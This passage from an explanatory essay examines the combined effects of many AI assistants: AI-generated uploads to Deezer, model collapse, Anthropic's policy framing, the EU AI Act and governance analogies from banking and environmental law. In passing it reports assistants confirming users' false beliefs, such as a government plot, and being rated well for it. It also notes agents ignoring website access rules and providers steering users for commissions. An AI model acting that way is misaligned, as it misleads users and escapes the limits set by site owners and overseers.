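Assistants can also add material to shared sources faster than anyone can sort through it, as has already happened to employers with job applications and to conferences with paper submissions. Some of the best figures come from music, because the streaming service Deezer tries to detect every fully AI-generated track. It received 10,000 such tracks a day in January 2025. By November it was receiving 50,000 a day, or 34% of all uploads, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025). Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reported that the share reached half in July 2026. In October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

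These tracks still make up only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically automated plays meant to collect royalties. If that rate still holds and AI tracks have 2% of streams, then up to 17 of every 1,000 streams are fake plays of AI music, and as few as three are people listening to it.

AI tracks' low share of streams is partly due to Deezer's own policies. Deezer labels these tracks, keeps them out of its recommendations, and plans a switch that lets listeners exclude them from searches. New music of any kind also competes with decades of older songs, so a small share of streams doesn't prove that listeners dislike AI music. The share was about 0.5% in November 2025 and has at least doubled in a year.

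Listeners can't easily filter out AI-generated music themselves. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users thought their playlists had no fully AI-generated music, while Deezer's internal data showed that 57% of its users had some. If the two groups are alike, at least 31% of users are wrong about their playlists (74 + 57 − 100).

Deezer's figures therefore describe a large influx of AI-generated tracks that one company can detect and limit. Most of the tracks presumably come from music generators rather than assistants in the full sense, although an assistant could also generate and upload them. AI-written text is harder to detect. Gabriel and colleagues cite an early OpenAI tool that recognised only 26% of AI-written English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. In a forum where AI wrote 100 of 1,000 posts, that tool would have flagged 26 AI posts and 81 human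 ones. Better detectors would improve these numbers, but a volunteer site would still have to run them and handle complaints from people wrongly accused.

### Models that learn from their own output

A related fear is that AI text will degrade future AI systems, an effect called *model collapse*. Developers train models on text from the web, and a growing part of that text comes from earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

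When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare kinds of text disappear first. Suppose 1% of texts are in a regional dialect, and each model learns from 100 texts written by the model before it. The chance that none of the 100 is in the dialect is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the dialect and can't pass it on.

Collapse of this kind depends on throwing the originals away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it, and the models did not collapse. The dialect example shows why. Every batch of 100 texts misstates the dialect's share a little by chance. If each batch replaces the one before, these errors add up, and after *t* generations the expected squared error is about *t* times that of the first batch. If the batches pile up, the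 newest one is only 1/*t* of the pile, so its error counts for 1/*t*² as much, and the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*² times the error of the first batch

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generations | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error if each batch replaces the last | 1 | about 10 | up to 100 |
| Squared error if the batches pile up | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same limit for a simple statistical model and found that larger models behaved similarly. Developers have good reason to keep their old data, and AI systems have improved rapidly since 2024 even as AI text has spread across the web. Researchers have measured collapse in the laboratory, but forecasts that it would happen elsewhere have not come true.

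Keeping the originals preserves what people had already written, but it doesn't supply texts about later events, so it can't replace the contributors a commons has lost. Labelling AI material, as Deezer does with AI tracks, would also help, because developers could then identify human material and give it more weight.

### What a question about accuracy would catch

Most checklists for assistants include accuracy, which covers part of the degradation of shared information that Gabriel and colleagues fear. If an assistant gives the wrong date for an election once in 1,000 answers, a large enough test will reveal the error. Gabriel and colleagues recommend that assistants cite their sources, which makes such mistakes easier to spot.

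The other effects can arise even when every answer is correct.

| Effect | What an accuracy test would find | A measurement that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers become alike | Each answer is good | Ask an open question 50 times and compare the spread with 50 people's answers |
| Readers stop visiting the source | The answer matches the source | Compare visits to similar pages with and without AI summaries |
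| A platform fills with generated material | Nothing false, since a song has no right answer | Count generated uploads and the attention they get |
| People form separate pictures of the world | Each picture is true as far as it goes | Ask the same question from the accounts of different users |

More accurate summaries can further reduce visits to the original articles, because people who expect mistakes open the article to check and stop once the summaries are reliable. Citing sources does not fully solve this, since Google's summaries already link to their sources.

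When an assistant tells people different facts about the same issue, the problem is easy to miss because each answer can be accurate. For example, a town might be voting on a bypass. One resident, who has often complained about traffic, asks an assistant about the plan and learns that it would take 4,000 lorries a day off the high street. A neighbour who loves birdwatching learns that it would cross a wetland. Both answers are true and both residents are satisfied, but each goes to the public meeting without the fact that matters most to the other. A developer could find this by asking the assistant the same question from both accounts and checking which main facts appear in only one answer.

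The developer can run both that comparison and the one with 50 repeated questions alone. Search engines, websites and platforms hold the figures on visits and uploads, and a single developer sees only part of them. Wikipedia publishes the number of visits each article gets from search engines, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could measure the effect there, but most publishers keep such records private.

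## Who could assess and steer all assistants together?

Information about the combined effects of many assistants is split between different people. In the race for check-ups, the clinic sees every enquiry, each company sees what its own users asked for, and only the receptionist hears from patients who can't get an appointment. Anyone who wanted to assess all the assistants together would need information from all of them. They could then act through the assistants, their providers, or an arrangement between providers. A *provider* here is a company that runs an assistant for many users, whether or not it also trained the model.

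| Place | What someone can see there | What they can change | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside each assistant | One user's request and whatever the assistant looks up | How every copy answers requests of that kind | Users may leave for an assistant with fewer scruples |
| At the provider | Conversations and actions of all its own users | Defaults and limits for all of them at once | It misses other companies' users, and steering its own gives it power over them |
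| Across providers | Totals and incidents that several companies report | Common identifiers, booking rules and pauses | Nobody has authority over all the companies, and each may gain by staying out |

### A thousand people ask the same question

A developer can train a model to treat each reply as a rule for everyone who might send the same request. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, includes an exercise in which Claude imagines that 1,000 different users have asked which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most of them are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should tell them what not to mix. It should be more hesitant to give detailed instructions for making the gas. Because so many people write to Claude, Anthropic considers Claude's decisions about how to respond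 "more like policies than individual choices".

Suppose a share *q* of the people who send a message would misuse the answer and do harm *L*, while each of the others would gain *b*. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − *q*) × *b* > *q* × *L*

If one in 1,000 people asking a question would misuse the answer, it is worth giving unless one misuse does more than 999 times as much harm as the answer does good for an ordinary user. If only one in a million would misuse it, that threshold rises to about a million times. Anthropic thinks some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even at that rate of misuse.

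This calculation adds up the users one by one, so it covers multiplied harm but not emergent harm. On a hot Saturday, 1,000 drivers in one city might ask for a quiet beach nearby, and none of them means any harm. If the assistant sends them all to the same beach and its car park has 200 spaces, 800 of them find it full. If there were five such beaches and the assistant picked one at random for each driver, only about 25 of the 1,000 would find a full car park. To think of picking at random, a developer has to consider what happens when all 1,000 users follow the advice, as well as what each of them asks.

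Anthropic applies this wider idea to opinions. It notes that Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society much more than one person doing the same. It wants Claude to help people reason for themselves and to avoid making everyone's views alike. This is the company's intention, and comparing Claude's answers with people's would show how far it succeeds.

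OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. One of its fixed principles forbids using the models for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or manipulation, so OpenAI too considers some effects on whole populations. Within such limits, OpenAI wants users to have as much freedom as possible. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the document on 18 August 2026, with the main changes concerning teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and clarity about what the assistant can do.

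Spreading drivers over five beaches would not hurt a provider, because its own users benefit. Limiting spare restaurant reservations is harder. OpenAI gives companies that build on its models broad latitude, and trusts that those with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". The same competition would put a company at a disadvantage if it restrained its users for the sake of other diners.

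How strongly it would do so depends on the company's size. In the town with 1,000 diners, a set of spare reservations was worth 3 points to its holder and cost the town 10 points. If one provider serves a share *s* of the diners, 10*s* of those points fall on its own users. A limit therefore benefits its users as a group if

10 × *s* > 3

which means that the provider needs more than 30% of the town. With half the town, a limit would leave its users 2 points better off on average, since each would give up 3 points and gain 5 from the tables that became free. Users of rival assistants would gain the same 5 points and give up nothing. Any one user could thus gain almost 3 points by switching to a rival. If enough of them did, the provider's share would fall below 30% and the limit would no longer pay.

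### What 1.5 million conversations reveal

A provider can also study how people use its assistant after release. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for those that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. The paper calls this risk *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

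One Claude model first screened out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as routine coding. A stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Software then grouped and summarised similar cases so researchers could study patterns without reading individual users' conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard with only four levels. The screening kept almost 90% of the test conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any measure, so the published rates may be slightly low.

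Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases. The last two columns of the table follow from them.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Chance of meeting one in 1,000 conversations | Cases in 1.5 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 54% | about 1,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 38% | about 700 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 15% | 250 |

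Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. In a severe case, an assistant might confirm a user's belief in a government plot, or a user might hand over many personal decisions. A reviewer who read 1,000 conversations could easily find no severe cases, or find one and dismiss it as a fluke. With hundreds of cases, the researchers could identify the topics where they occur. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software.

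Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion among them. The estimate multiplies Claude's rate by the number of conversations, so it assumes that the other chatbot has the same rate.

Complaints would not have revealed the problem, because users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average where users seemed to have acted on the assistant's words or judgments and regretted it, but people who had acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations well. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't determine why, because the kind of people who send ratings may also have changed.

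The study is also limited because it uses only one firm's data. It covers Claude's consumer app, but not Anthropic's competitors or the products that other companies build on Claude. For privacy reasons, the researchers analysed single transcripts, so they could not follow one person over months. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards also work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. The data also exclude people who don't use Claude, though they may be harmed by what its users do.

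The gap is wider for harms that come from competition. If 3,000 patients use assistants from four companies in equal numbers, each company sees 750 patients who want an early check-up. It doesn't see the other 2,250, the four doctors' total capacity, or the callers who get no appointment. So even if it searched its records for trouble, it would find only satisfied customers.

### A crowd that somebody can steer

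A provider that can spread 1,000 drivers over five beaches can also send them all to the one whose car park pays it a commission. Each driver would still get a pleasant beach and have no reason to suspect the recommendation. To tell the two policies apart, an outsider would need the answers given to many users and records of any commissions.

Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, fears that a few firms will gain this power over much of the economy. They could charge merchants high fees for access to users, favour advertisers, set prices from personal data and decide which political news people see. Since mid-2026 all the major AI companies have released personal agents, and some can connect them to products people already use. By Colville's count, Google's assistant draws on 29 Google products and Microsoft's on 18 of its own. OpenAI, in *Inside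 our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), rejects AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few".

Colville's argument is a forecast about a market that is only months old. It depends on people being able to change agents easily, so that a firm that mistreats its users will lose them. But the restaurant calculation shows that easy switching also lets users leave a company that limits them for other people's benefit. A dominant provider whose users were locked in could enforce a fair limit on reservations, but it could also abuse those users. If the same limit applied to every provider, users could switch freely without escaping it.

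### Equipment that rivals would have to share

Chan and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), describe technical systems outside the agents that could make such common rules possible. They compare these systems to HTTPS, which lets a browser connect securely to any website, whoever built either of them. Some of the systems would link an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, which the clinic would need to enforce one booking per patient. Others would shape how agents interact, or help people detect and reverse harm.

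The clinic could also open an *agent channel*, an entrance only for automated visitors, so that their traffic doesn't slow the booking page people use. It could use a *rollback* to undo a batch of mistaken bookings. It could also send an incident report to a body that collects reports from other clinics and might notice that they all had trouble on the same morning.

More than 100 participants from 13 countries, including researchers from AI companies, met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They concluded that people know little about what agents do together on the web. They asked researchers to develop agent identifiers, reputation systems, ways to monitor the companies whose computers run the agents, and effective points for intervention. They also want markets, mediation and contracts that suit AI agents. In their view, identification has advanced furthest,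 while most tools for monitoring agents still work only inside one company's system. Some popular agents ignore the files that set out where automated visitors may go on a website. The participants didn't all agree on which priorities matter most, and they warned that technical solutions would be far from sufficient without policy.

Companies can monitor their assistants together without handing over their records. Suppose four providers want to know how many of the restaurant bookings their assistants made in a town last week were later cancelled, but none wants its rivals to see its own count. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. Each provider reports only its adjusted count. The random numbers cancel out when the four reports are added up, leaving the true total.

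| Provider | Cancelled bookings (secret) | Net effect of the random numbers | Number it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | +517 | 1,117 |
| B | 450 | −302 | 148 |
| C | 300 | +88 | 388 |
| D | 150 | −303 | −153 |
| **Total** | **1,500** | **0** | **1,500** |

If the same method gives a total of 4,000 bookings, the town learns that assistants cancel 37.5% of what they book. Because each company's figures are secret, nobody can tell which provider is responsible or whether one of them lied. An auditor with access to each company's records could check, but someone would have to appoint one.

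Once the companies share a measure, they could also agree on a circuit breaker. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and end trading for the day when it falls 20%. These rules use one published number and fixed thresholds. A similar rule for clinics might close the live calendar to assistants when enquiries reach ten times their usual level, and allocate appointments by a daily draw until enquiries fall.

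A badly designed circuit breaker can worsen a rush. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after 7%. It closed the market twice in four days before the regulator suspended it. Many observers thought that traders had hurried to sell before the halt. Assistants that knew the clinic's threshold might likewise check more often as the clinic neared it.

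How much of this anyone can impose depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by the rules that the interacting agents share:

- *Singular governance.* One organisation governs every agent, as in an insurer's internal claims system, and can change any of them.
- *Federated governance.* Several organisations bring agents to a shared place, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. None of them can control the whole system alone.
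- *Open environments.* Agents meet on public infrastructure without a central authority.

The controls move further out of a single organisation's reach at each step, and Reid and colleagues find that some risks fall to no existing actor. Assistants compete for check-ups in an open environment. A national health service could change that by accepting automated bookings only through one network, whose members would follow a common rule on requests per patient. The competition would then take place in a federated network, where somebody could enforce the rule. But the service would also decide which companies' assistants may see a doctor's calendar, and a small new provider might wait a long time for admission.

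Contracts and mediators helped agents cooperate in laboratory games, but they too need a place whose owner can make the agents use them.

### What European law calls systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines *systemic risk* as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose AI models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can designate other models, using criteria that include the number of users. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect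 the models from theft.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They must also look for other systemic risks. The code's list of possible sources includes the number of users and interactions with other AI systems.

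A developer could therefore assess a joint breakdown of thousands of products that run on its model. This fits the definition fairly well because a fault in one model spreads to everything built on it. Congestion at clinics fits badly, since checking a calendar every five minutes takes no advanced capability and the developer is responsible only for its own model, even if most of the enquiries come from its rivals' assistants. Many agents running on several small models could cause the same congestion even though these rules covered none of the models.

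The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but is still bound by the Act.

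### From testing banks to testing the banking system

Before the financial crisis of 2008, bank supervisors mostly asked whether each bank had enough *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs losses, for the risks it took. This approach misses the losses banks cause one another when they protect themselves. Suppose ten banks each hold $100 of the same bond and have $8 of capital. A worried bank sells $20 of the bond, which lowers the price by 0.5% and costs the bank 40 cents on its remaining $80. If all ten make the same prudent sale, the price falls by 5% and each bank loses $4, half of its capital.

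In 2009 US supervisors tested the 19 largest banks at the same time against the same hypothetical recession. They found that ten needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital, and regular stress tests followed. A common scenario shows whether many banks would be weak at once, though most of the calculation still treats each bank's losses separately.

The Bank of England went further in an exercise completed in 2024. It gave about 50 institutions, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, the same market shock and asked how each would respond. It worked out the combined effect of their responses on the markets, told the participants and asked again. Some firms turned out to be counting on loans that the banks didn't plan to make.

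A regulator could apply this method to assistants without examining the inner workings of any provider's model. It would send every provider the same scenario, say 3,000 patients in one town who want early check-ups, and each provider would report what its assistants did. The regulator would combine the reports, calculate the new waiting times and send them back for another round. The laboratory experiments have shown that such feedback matters, because agents that saw the previous day's traffic results changed roads together.

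Bank supervision is an imperfect model for overseeing assistants. A bank's losses and capital are both measured in money, so a supervisor can order it to hold more capital. Lost variety in published writing and an eighty-year-old's wait for a doctor have no such common unit, and no reserve can cover them. Banks also need a licence and can fail from their own mistakes, whereas an assistant's provider loses nothing when patients who phone a clinic can't get appointments. Providers replace their models every few months, so results from spring may describe products that nobody uses by autumn. Supervisors could draw on decades of recessions when choosing their scenarios, but there is no comparable record of widespread assistant use.

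### Many small discharges into one river

Environmental law has dealt for longer with harm that no single source causes. US regulations of 1978 required federal agencies to consider a project's *cumulative impact*, its effect when added to those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. Such an impact could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". EU law likewise requires developers of large projects to describe how the projects' effects combine with those of other existing or approved projects.

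American water law turns the total into limits for each polluter. Where a river is too dirty, the authorities set the largest amount of a pollutant that it can take each day and divide it up:

total = allowances for factories and sewage works + allowance for diffuse and natural sources + safety margin

If a river can take 100 kilograms of a pollutant a day, the authorities might keep 10 as a margin and assume that 30 wash in from farmland, which leaves 60 for the factories. An inspector can then check each factory alone, because the authorities have already worked out how much all of them may discharge together.

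The clinic could use the same arithmetic. If its calendar can handle 60 enquiries a minute, it might keep six in reserve and four for people who use the website themselves. The remaining 50 a minute would allow each of the 3,000 assistants one enquiry an hour. A reviewer could then test whether a single assistant stays within that limit.

But authorities can count factories because each one stands in one place and needs a permit before it discharges anything, whereas nobody applies for permission before giving an assistant a standing request. If the number of assistants doubles in a month, each assistant's allowance halves, and every provider has to change its product. Unlike pollutants, patients can also respond to the limits, and may open second accounts to get a second allowance. Some harms from assistants have no total to divide, since nobody can say how much sameness in job applications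 or stories a society can bear.

The American rule on cumulative impacts has also proved fragile. The federal government dropped the definition in 2020, restored it in 2022 and withdrew the whole set of regulations in 2025. That year the Supreme Court also ruled that an agency reviewing a railway in Utah did not have to assess the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage elsewhere, because those were separate projects.
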